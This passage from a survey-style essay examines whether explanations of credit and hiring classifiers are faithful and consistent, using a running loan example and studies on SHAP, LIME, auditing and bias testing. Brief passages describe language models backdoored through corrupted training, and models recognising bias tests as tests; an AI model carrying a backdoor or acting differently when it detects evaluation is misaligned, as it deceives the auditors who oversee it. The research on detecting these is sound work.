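SHAP's numbers are correct here, because Lena's plan lowers her band compared with the average customer and raises it compared with other low-mileage drivers, and the two effects cancel out. But a customer who reads that her plan had "zero importance" is unlikely to realize that it had two opposing effects.

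*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the bank records both yearly income and monthly salary. One training run may produce a network that relies mostly on income, and another an equally accurate network that relies mostly on salary. If the ranking is faithful to each network, it changes between them and so isn't stable. A single ranking for both is either wrong about one of them or incomplete because it leaves the two features tied. The proof is computer-checked and applies to any type of model. Averaging over many trained networks is one way to get a stable ranking, but that ranking may not be faithful to the one network that refused Ines.

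### Would a perfect explanation be the model itself?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. For important decisions, she recommends using a model that people can read instead of explaining a black box.

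Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, acknowledged that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so LIME aims only for local accuracy. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use the same argument against explainable AI as a whole in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly 50 researchers. They would rather have experts verify a system's predictions, but they still consider the tools useful for finding faults.

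Rudin's argument works best against explanations that substitute a simpler formula for the model, as LIME does, but it doesn't show that every short explanation is false. "With a debt of 10,000 euros, you would have been approved" is exactly true of Ines, though it leaves out nearly everything about the classifier. A sufficient reason is also exactly true, even if it describes little of the decision boundary. An incomplete explanation is a problem only if people think it is complete.

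Some philosophers also defend explanations that are partly false. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez agrees that opaque models cannot have explanations in the traditional sense, which requires explanations to be true. He argues that people should aim for understanding instead, and that it can come from what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". For example, engineers use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although relativity has replaced it. *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, by Knoks and Raleigh, summarises a similar argument by Will Fleisher. He argues that scientific models leave things out to show a causal pattern and that LIME does the same for a network, so imperfect faithfulness is no reason in principle to reject it.

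Knoks and Raleigh are sympathetic, but they note that scientists who simplify a bridge or an economy choose what to leave out and have some idea of when it will matter. People who simplify a neural network don't know what it does, so they can't tell which omissions are safe. Other critics are harsher. Babic and colleagues, who write about medical AI, call the result "ersatz understanding", and Durán compares these methods to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the paths of the planets from a false account of how they move.

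The difference is smaller than it looks, because a bank can query its classifier as often as it wants. If LIME's formula predicts that Ines would be approved with a debt of 9,000 euros, the bank can run that case through the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting each explanation with a measure of how well the formula fits the altered copies. Such checks can show where a simplification fails, but only for the cases someone tries.

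Whether an idealisation is acceptable also depends on who uses it. An engineer looking for faults can use a formula that is right about most applicants similar to Ines, because a few errors will not hide a general pattern. But Ines needs the formula to be right about her own application, because otherwise she may spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

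## Can one explanation accompany opposite decisions?

Ines can test part of the bank's explanation without access to its classifier by asking other applicants what the bank told them. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) give the example of a bouncer who turns someone away from a club and says it is because of their white shoes. If he then lets in another person with white shoes, the shoes were not the true reason for the rejection.

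Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turned this idea into two measures, consistency and sufficiency.

### Two measures of faithfulness

Suppose a classifier f gives each case x a decision f(x), and an explanation method e gives it an explanation e(x). The measures for a single case x are:

- consistency = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ]
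- sufficiency = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ ]

Here x′ is a case drawn at random from those the classifier is used on in practice. Consistency is the probability that x′ got the same decision as the case being explained, given that it received the same explanation. Sufficiency covers every case the explanation is true of, including cases that received a different explanation. Averaging either measure over all cases gives a score for the whole method.

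Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a landscape photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency depends only on the photographs that received the explanation "contains a zebra", while sufficiency depends on all photographs that contain a zebra, including one whose explanation was "contains a baobab tree".

A sufficient reason in Darwiche and Hirth's sense always has a sufficiency of 1, because it fixes the decision in every possible case. But an explanation that isn't a sufficient reason can also have a sufficiency of 1, if its exceptions never occur in practice.

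### Ten applicants

Suppose ten people apply to the bank. It uses its usual rule, which requires an income of at least 20,000 euros plus twice the debt, and sends each applicant a one-line explanation. Amounts are in thousands of euros.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Decision | Explanation received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 40 | 15 | refuse | income below 45 |
| Ben | 30 | 10 | refuse | income below 45 |
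| Clara | 35 | 12 | refuse | income below 45 |
| David | 42 | 5 | approve | debt below 10 |
| Elif | 38 | 4 | approve | debt below 10 |
| Goran | 30 | 2 | approve | debt below 10 |
| Hana | 25 | 0 | approve | debt below 10 |
| Ivo | 44 | 8 | approve | debt below 10 |
| Jonas | 60 | 15 | approve | income above 50 |
| Lea | 70 | 20 | approve | income above 50 |

Three people received the explanation "income below 45", and the bank refused all three, so the explanation's consistency is 3/3 = 1. But eight of the ten applicants earn less than 45,000 euros, and the bank approved five of them, so the explanation's sufficiency is only 3/8, or 0.375. Ines will find nothing wrong if she only compares letters with Ben and Clara, but talking to David would show her that an income below 45,000 euros is not enough for a refusal.

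The other two explanations score 1 on both measures, so the average sufficiency for all ten applicants is (3 × 0.375 + 7 × 1) / 10, or about 0.81. That average is fairly high, even though the explanation fails for everyone the bank refused.

The scores can also differ in the other direction. All ten applicants earn at least 25,000 euros. If the bank cited this fact only to Jonas and Ines, the explanation's consistency would be 0.5, because they received opposite decisions. Its sufficiency for Jonas would be 0.7, because the bank approved seven of the ten.

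An explanation method can be perfectly consistent without citing anything that affected the decision. The bank could mention income in every refusal and debt in every approval, even if its classifier used only postcodes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) showed that some explanation methods can learn to do this when their training rewards them for choosing features that let someone predict the decision. The choice of feature then reveals the decision, whatever the feature's value.

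Whether low sufficiency makes a letter false depends on what the letter claims. Lenders in the United States must state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and a lender that lists low income among several main factors hasn't claimed that low income alone was enough. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that anyone choosing a measure must justify the choice by the setting. In this literature, "sufficiency" can also mean how little a model's confidence falls when its input is reduced to the words the explanation cites.

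### Explanations that fit only one person

The bank could tell Ines that it refused her because she earns exactly 40,000 euros, owes exactly 15,000 and was born in Porto on 3 May 1991. If nobody else fits that description, the explanation scores 1 on both measures, because no other case can contradict it. But Ines can't learn from it how the bank treats anyone else, or whether it would lend to her if she paid off some of her debt.

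Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, point out that an explanation which merely repeats the decision is perfectly faithful but useless. A very general explanation, such as an identical letter to everyone, can also score well if most decisions are the same. If a bank refuses 90% of its applicants, two random applicants get the same decision with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so that is the letter's average consistency. A real explanation method that scored 0.82 at this bank would do no better than the letter.

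Auditors usually have only a sample of cases, which makes very detailed explanations harder to assess. For each case, Dasgupta and colleagues calculate what share of the other sampled cases with the same explanation got the same decision. If no other sampled case has that explanation, the case scores 0. The letter about Ines's birthday therefore has a true consistency of 1 but an estimated consistency of 0.

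A better estimator would not solve this problem. Dasgupta and colleagues compare two explanation methods on an infinite population. The first gives every case its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. The second gives each explanation to exactly two cases with opposite decisions, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample will almost certainly not contain both members of any pair, so the two methods will look the same.

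### How common methods scored

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested explanations that highlight words in film reviews. They trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using a collection of 10,433 reviews. Highlighting the word the classifier weighted most heavily scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. Anchors, a later method by LIME's developers that looks for a simple rule covering the case, scored 0.54 and 0.61. Always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. Highlighting the whole review scored zero on both measures, although its true scores are 1.

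They then trained classifiers on six standard datasets and estimated the consistency of SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. SHAP's exact values scored 0.03 or less on every dataset, because hardly any two cases had exactly the same values. Yet SHAP's true consistency is perfect, because two cases with the same SHAP values have the same total and therefore the same output.

Dasgupta and colleagues made the explanations coarser to get usable estimates. They cut SHAP and LIME values to one decimal place and, for counterfactuals, recorded only whether each feature went up or down. The table shows the results for these coarser explanations.

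| Dataset | Number of classes | SHAP | LIME | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 2 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Heart disease | 2 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Forest type | 7 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Medieval scribes | 12 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Chess | 17 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

These numbers are a poor guide to which method is best because they depend heavily on the rounding. On the data about medieval scribes, SHAP's score rises from 0.05 to 0.71 if the comparison uses only the sign of each share. The scores also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different proportions of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other.

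The table leaves out sufficiency because it is unclear when a list of SHAP or LIME weights applies to another person. It is clear when a rule from Anchors does. Anchors produced one such rule for a 38-year-old man in farming or fishing whom the classifier put in the lower income class. The classifier put all 2,364 people in the test data who received this rule in the lower class, so the rule's consistency was 1. The rule was true of 7,438 people, and the classifier put 389 of them in the higher class, so its sufficiency was 0.95.

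LIME can give the same explanation for opposite decisions even without rounding. Dasgupta and colleagues used a classifier that takes two numbers and outputs "blue" if they have the same sign and "red" if they don't. It classifies (2.5, 0.5) as blue and (−2.5, 0.5) as red. In both cases, LIME gave the second number a weight of 0.44 in support of the decision and gave the first number no importance. Near the first case, a positive second number leads to blue, and near the second case it leads to red. The explanations don't show this difference because LIME measures support for whichever class the classifier chose. Dancy's view of reasons allows the same fact to favour opposite conclusions in different cases, but here the explanation leaves out the first number, which determines whether a positive second number favours blue or red.

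### Checking an explanation against its neighbours

When no two explanations are identical, an auditor can still check whether each one is right about similar cases. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied how many cases this takes. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each, but cannot choose the cases or inspect the model.

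In their framework, an explanation of a case x consists of a region R around x and a simple classifier g that is supposed to agree with the real classifier f inside R. For example, the bank might tell Ines that it refuses everyone who earns between 38,000 and 42,000 euros and owes between 14,000 and 16,000. The framework covers Anchors, LIME and gradient-based methods, but not SHAP, which doesn't specify a region.

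They measure errors in two steps:

- local loss: L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ]
- explainability loss: L_γ = Pr[ L(x) ≥ γ ]

The local loss is the share of cases in the region that the explanation gets wrong. For a rule from Anchors, it is one minus the sufficiency. The auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates L_γ, the share of all explanations with a local loss of at least γ. If γ is 0.1 and L_γ is 0.2, a fifth of the explanations are wrong about at least a tenth of the cases in their regions. An explanation whose region contains only Ines again gets a perfect score, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call such explanations "obviously worthless".

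Auditing a smaller region requires a larger sample because only cases inside the region can contradict its explanation. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 falls in Ines's region. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would contain 0.1 neighbours on average, so the auditor would usually find none. Finding 50 would require about 500,000 applicants.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write λ for the share of all cases that falls in the smallest region. They prove that an auditor cannot be sure of an accurate estimate if the number of cases n satisfies:

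- n ≤ c₀ / ( ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

Here ε is the larger of two small error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. With a sample no larger than this, every auditing procedure has some classifier and explanation method for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so halving the size of the smallest region roughly doubles the number of cases required. The paper also describes a procedure that needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, so explanations with large regions can be audited.

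In their own example, the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong about at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

The theorem is less drastic than this figure suggests. With the constants in the proof, a λ of one in a billion and tolerances of 0.01, it shows that samples of up to about 73,000 cases are too small. A regulator could collect more than that, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that a somewhat larger sample would be enough. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use examples, not measurements, to support their claim that real explanations have tiny regions.

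### What applicants can learn by pooling their letters

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users, even with an organisation to coordinate them, can never audit explanations from its own decisions and letters. That is convincing if the group wants to estimate how faithful a complex system's explanations are overall, but refuting one broad claim is much easier. If the bank tells Ines that it refuses everyone who earns less than 45,000 euros, David's approval proves it wrong. This gives a bank that wants to avoid such challenges a motive to explain its decisions narrowly, as Schauer's deciders have to state narrow reasons.

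Finding contradictions is easier for someone who can submit invented applications. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks on German credit records, then replaced up to four fields in a person's record (employment, sex/marital status, age and foreigner status) with another person's. Replacing all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, which would expose any explanation that claimed these facts were irrelevant. Replacing only sex/marital status changed it in 0.27%. They estimated that a tester would need 160 pairs of applications to be confident of noticing the first effect and 2,555 for the second. Applicants who can only compare real letters will rarely find two people who differ only in these fields.

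Günther and colleagues, including Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, later obtained a more general result. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that was possible before. If a classifier can be arbitrarily complex, SHAP values, gradients, ordinary counterfactuals and rules with exceptions are all uninformative, and so is any finite number of them. A complex enough classifier can fit each explanation by changing its boundary in a tiny area and still decide every other case in the sample either way. This result covers only what the explanations rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some classifiers very unlikely.

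If the bank could guarantee that no change smaller than paying off 5,000 euros would have got Ines the loan, she would know that it refuses everyone whose figures are closer to hers than that. Günther and colleagues show that such a counterfactual, or a rule without exceptions, is informative even for complex classifiers. However, most programs that search for counterfactuals cannot guarantee that they have found the smallest change. Other kinds of explanation become informative if the applicant knows that the boundary is simple, for instance because the classifier is a decision tree with only a few levels.

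### Auditors with more access

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend independent auditors with more access to the model, though sometimes an auditor only needs to be able to choose its own queries. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a large language model with a calculator audited clinical prediction networks without seeing their weights. It chose a reference case, searched for departures from it, and measured and described them. Short scripts did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. The language model also reported the networks' random quirks as faithfully as the patterns the researchers had planted.

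Access to a model's internals matters more when the company may be lying to the auditor. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a company that sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that saw only the decisions stayed at about 0.5, even with 1,400 queries per classifier. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the detector also saw the raw output, by another 0.06 with the network's last hidden layer, and by 0.05 with its first. But for estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions, extra queries helped much more than extra access.

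Some tampering leaves traces in a model's explanations. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tested language models that classify a text and explain their decision, after attackers had corrupted their training to make them produce a chosen label. The attack often changed the label without producing an explanation that fitted the text, and an auditor could detect this mismatch from a single query. Detection was harder when attackers also disguised the explanation, and the tests could not show whether an explanation had caused the decision.

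Cryptography can make explanations checkable without revealing the model. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) object that consistency checks require customers to collect many other people's explanations. In their system, the bank first publishes a code that commits it to one model. With each letter it sends a zero-knowledge proof that lets Ines verify that the bank computed her LIME explanation correctly from that model. In tests on neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. This would stop the bank from inventing explanations or using a different model to produce them. It would not correct the faults of LIME itself, so the blue case and the red case would still get the same explanation, each with a valid proof.

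## How are decisions tested for consistency across similar cases?

Dasgupta and colleagues compared people who had received the same explanation. An auditor can also ignore explanations and check whether a classifier makes the same decision about similar people. She might compare Ines with the applicants whose finances are closest to hers, submit copies of Ines's file with one detail changed, or send the file to several equally accurate classifiers.

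### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle that similar people deserve similar treatment into a mathematical condition, now known as individual fairness. For every two people x and y:

- D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two people, from 0 if they are alike for the task to 1 if they are as different as possible. M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for x, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. For example, if Ines has a 40% chance of a loan, an applicant at a distance of 0.05 from her must have a chance between 35% and 45%.

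The condition uses probabilities because a classifier that gives definite answers will nearly always break it. If a row of applicants all earn 40,000 euros and their debts rise from 9,000 to 11,000 euros in one-euro steps, the bank approves the first person and refuses the last, so two neighbours somewhere in the row get different decisions. Under the bank's rule, those neighbours owe 10,000 and 10,001 euros, and a different rule would only move the split to another pair.

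The same argument applies to any classifier that uses both classes, as long as a chain of small steps connects a case in one class to a case in the other. A classifier can avoid the problem only if there is a gap between the real cases in the two classes. For example, if nobody owed between 8,000 and 12,000 euros, the bank's boundary would not separate any close neighbours.

The bank could spread the jump out by making random decisions. It could lower the chance of approval gradually, from 100% at a debt of 10,000 euros to zero at 15,000, or one percentage point for every 50 euros. Applicants with similar debts would then have almost the same chance of approval. But two people who both owed 12,500 euros would each have a 50% chance, and the bank might approve one and refuse the other.

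### Who counts as similar?

Since an ordinary classifier must decide some very similar cases differently, an auditor needs a standard for which differences may affect the decision. Dwork and colleagues express this standard as the distance d. They want it to be public and open to discussion, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They admit that justifying the distance is one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

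Comparing people's recorded figures is not enough to identify similar cases. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, who may be similarly likely to have a stroke. Among the bank's applicants, E earns 50,000 euros and owes 20,000, while Ines earns 40,000 and owes 15,000, yet the bank's formula gives both a score of −1. Someone who earns 40,000 and owes 10,000 has figures closer to Ines's, but the bank approves that person. An auditor could use the bank's score to measure similarity, but then the bank would be deciding who counts as alike.

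### A score for neighbours

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, proposed a score that compares each decision with the decisions about the most similar people in the data:

- consistency = 1 − (1/N) × Σ | ŷₙ − average ŷ of the k nearest neighbours of n |

N is the number of people, and ŷₙ is 1 if the classifier approves person n and 0 if it refuses. (The formula printed in the paper divides by k in the wrong place. With five neighbours, it would give a classifier that approves everyone a score of only 0.2.)

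Suppose five applicants each earn 40,000 euros, and the auditor compares each one with the two others whose debts are closest. Debts are in thousands of euros.

| Debt | Decision | Nearest debts | Neighbours' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 and 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 and 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 9 and 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 0 | 11 and 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

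The differences add up to 1.5, so the score is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7. The bank applied its rule without error, but its score is below 1 because three of the five people have a neighbour across the boundary. A bank that did the opposite and lent only to the two people with the largest debts would also score 0.7, and one that refused everyone would score 1.

The score is more useful for comparing classifiers on the same people. Zemel and colleagues did this with records of 1,000 German bank customers, 45,222 people in the Adult income data and 147,473 patients. Their method, which tries to hide membership of a protected group from the classifier, was more consistent than the three alternatives on all three datasets. But they measured similarity by the recorded features, so the comparison doesn't show that the people counted as neighbours were alike in the ways that matter.

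### Changing only the name

An auditor can test for consistency by taking a file and changing one detail that she judges should make no difference, such as the applicant's name. She doesn't need a general measure of similarity to do this. Economists have long tested employers this way, by sending them fictitious applications under different names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States, answering "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively White on one and distinctively Black on the other. The table shows four of the models.

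| Model | "Yes" only to the White name | "Yes" only to the Black name | Net gap in percentage points | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 in favour of White names | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 in favour of Black names | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14 in favour of Black names | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 2.3% |

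Gao and colleagues concentrate on the net gap. The 2023 model favoured White names, while every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap. But the net gap is a poor measure of consistency, because decisions in opposite directions cancel out. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name isn't helped when someone else gets one because of his. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, yet it decided 1,775 pairs differently. Gemma-4-31B had a significant gap but decided only 547 pairs differently, so it was about three times as consistent.

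Some of the 1,775 differences may be noise. Gao and colleagues used a setting that makes a model always give its most likely answer, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers to identical requests. An auditor can estimate the noise by submitting the same application twice.

### Changing the neighbourhood on a loan application

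*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused. Each application came from a neighbourhood with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The researchers made a second copy of each application, replacing the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area and leaving the applicant's finances unchanged.

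The copies differed from the original applications in two details, the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and its income relative to the area. Three of the four models refused the originals significantly more often than the copies. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods but only 34.0% of their copies. The incomes matched closely but not exactly, so a small part of the gap might come from income.

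The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made nearly the same decisions about both versions, but when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the one from the minority neighbourhood. The difference was statistically significant in 12 of 15 comparisons. An audit of decisions alone would have missed it, although a longer list of reasons could leave an applicant with more to put right before applying again. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably reduce the gaps, and sometimes widened them.

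### What else changed?

It is hard to change a person's apparent identity without changing anything else. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five language models to estimate a salary. The average estimate was between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for male versions, depending on the model and the recruiter role it was given. But the male and female versions also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

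For 300 of the CVs, the researchers separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from the effect of the descriptions. Where they could detect the first effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Whether an employer may pay more for a "decisive" applicant is a separate question from whether it may pay more for a man. An auditor who tested only CVs that differed in both ways could not tell whether she had found a preference for decisive applicants or for men.

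The format of the test matters too. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. In their main tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest effect of race they measured on rankings.

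When all four candidates had identical files apart from their names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. The ties may simply reflect identical qualifications rather than good behaviour prompted by an obvious test, because the models also ranked candidates equal when the files differed only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised tests, in which the candidates' qualifications varied and the names rotated among them. They conclude that passing in one format does not count as passing in the others. Their results are also averages for groups, so an average of zero could hide individual reversals like those of GPT-5.4-mini.

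Auditors can also keep the case the same and change the instructions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two language models the same social media posts with more and less detailed versions of a moderation policy. One model made the same decision at every level of detail for 95% of posts, and the other for 96%. Figures this high are easy to reach if few posts break the rules. The decisions that changed are not necessarily faults, because a more detailed policy should change some decisions.

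An altered copy tests only the detail the auditor thought to change, and only in the files she chose. For example, changing the hometown in Susan's file would not have revealed the college's bias towards rich hometowns.

### The same case before different classifiers

A bank that trains its classifier twice may get two classifiers that are equally accurate but disagree about Ines. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) shows how much such classifiers can disagree, using 100 invented cases with two yes-or-no features. There are 25 cases for each of the four combinations of features, and A to D are four classifiers with straight boundaries.

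| First feature | Second feature | Correct class | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | − | − | − | − | + |
| no | yes | + | + | + | − | + |
| yes | no | + | + | − | + | + |
| yes | yes | − | + | − | − | − |

Each of the four classifiers is wrong about one kind of case and right about the other 75 cases, and no straight boundary classifies more cases correctly. Yet any two classifiers give different answers on 50 cases, and on every case at least one of the four differs from the others.

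Marx and colleagues measure this in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one competing classifier. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the developer switched to a single competitor. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

Accurate classifiers leave less room for disagreement. When two classifiers put a case in different classes and there are only two classes, one of them must be wrong. They therefore cannot disagree more often than the two of them make mistakes. If the chosen classifier has an error rate R and competitors may be worse by at most ε, then:

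- discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε

With a tolerance of one percentage point, at most 11% of decisions can differ if the error rate is 5%, and at most 67% if it is 33%.

Marx and colleagues then studied 5,380 records from the COMPAS data, using simple linear classifiers that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Among classifiers within one percentage point of the best one's accuracy, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets about reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. The researchers searched for the competing classifiers that disagree most, so these figures measure how much disagreement is possible rather than how much a developer would usually get. When they instead trained 1,100 classifiers with a standard program, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy was 7%.

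### How often would two classifiers agree?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured typical disagreement. They trained many classifiers by the same method on different random samples of the training data, then calculated the probability that two of them would agree about a given person:

- self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of classifiers, of which B₀ predict one class and B₁ the other. If 90 of 100 classifiers reject Ines, her self-consistency is 1 − 1,800/9,900, or about 0.82. If the classifiers split evenly, her self-consistency is about 0.5, and her result depends almost entirely on which one the bank happens to use.

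With 101 classifiers trained on the COMPAS data, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. On the Adult income data, most people scored above 0.9. How arbitrary the decisions are therefore depends heavily on the data and the task.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that a group of classifiers should vote on each case and leave it undecided if its self-consistency is too low. On the Adult data, the classifiers would have been wrong on almost 40% of the cases set aside, compared with 17% of all cases for a typical single classifier. Setting those cases aside therefore avoids many mistakes as well as arbitrary decisions. But with a self-consistency threshold of 0.75, the simplest version of the method would leave almost half the COMPAS cases for someone else to decide.

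Researchers have since extended the idea to language models. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine two signs of instability: how narrowly a group of models decides a case, and how much each model's output varies when its internal representation of the input changes slightly. The method sends unstable cases to a human expert. Compared with checking a single model, it let far fewer mistakes through without review and sent only moderately more cases to the expert. Banerjee and colleagues warn that it may miss a mistake that all the models make.

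### What a pass or a failure shows

A bank that refuses everyone passes all these tests. Ines gets the same answer as her neighbours, changing her name doesn't change the decision, and a second classifier that also refuses everyone agrees with the first. Dwork and colleagues point out that a classifier which gives everyone the same chance of each outcome always satisfies their condition, so they ask for the most useful classifier among those that satisfy it. An auditor should likewise report accuracy alongside consistency.

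A classifier can also pass these tests by consistently relying on something irrelevant. Suppose the bank refuses everyone from certain postcodes. Swapping names won't reveal this, and retrained classifiers will agree with one another if they all learn the same pattern from the old decisions. Comparing nearest neighbours reveals it only if the auditor leaves postcodes out of her measure of similarity and finds people with similar finances inside and outside the refused postcodes. If she includes postcodes, most of Ines's nearest neighbours may live near her, which would make the bank appear consistent.

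A failed consistency test can also have an innocent explanation. An auditor who sees only the applicants' income and debt would call the loan officer inconsistent for refusing Ines and approving Farah, because those figures leave out Farah's repayment record. The same can happen with a classifier if the auditor doesn't have all its inputs, so she should ask what else was in the two files before accusing the bank.

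Altered copies are better evidence of a fault because the auditor controls the whole file. If a new name changes the decision more often than resubmitting the same file does, then the name, or something the model associates with it, affected the result. This doesn't show how strongly, because a tiny effect can reverse a decision near the decision boundary, while a much larger one may change nothing for an applicant far from it. A few altered copies can also miss a fault that affects only rare cases.

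Equally accurate classifiers may disagree about a case because the data contain too little information to settle it. Their disagreement then shows that a confident decision is unjustified, but it does not show that any classifier used an improper consideration.

### Did a decision that depends on the seed have a reason?

Training usually involves a random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that changing only the seed can significantly alter a fine-tuned language model's individual predictions, even when its overall accuracy hardly changes.

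The bank's six training examples did not settle whether an applicant's income must exceed twice their debt by 20,000 euros or by 16,000. Nora earns 37,000 euros and owes 10,000, so her income exceeds twice her debt by 17,000, which meets only the lower threshold. Suppose the random seed determined which threshold the program learned, and the bank's program learned the higher one, which refuses her.

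Nora's refusal had a reason in the functional sense of Baum and colleagues. The classifier used her income and debt, and the bank can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with a debt of 8,000 euros. But that reason explains the refusal only once the line is in place. The full explanation includes the seed, which has nothing to do with Nora and doesn't count against lending to her. The bank can therefore explain its decision, but its training examples give it no normative reason to refuse her rather than approve her.

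The bank could fairly defend having a line by replying that it has to go somewhere. The voting age could have been 17 or 19 instead of 18, and a person who is a day too young has no special complaint. But legislators chose the voting age openly and can be asked to defend it, whereas the bank may not know that another line was available. If it did know, it could send people like Nora, who fall between the two lines, to a loan officer.

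Whether the bank wronged her is a further question. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they apply the word to decisions made by a method that serves the decider's aims less well than another available method would. A lender that uses a poor method loses money, but it has no duty to applicants to make money efficiently. They make exceptions for lenders that have promised to use certain criteria or led applicants to rely on them. Racial discrimination also wrongs people, but not because it is arbitrary, since it can serve a lender's aims.

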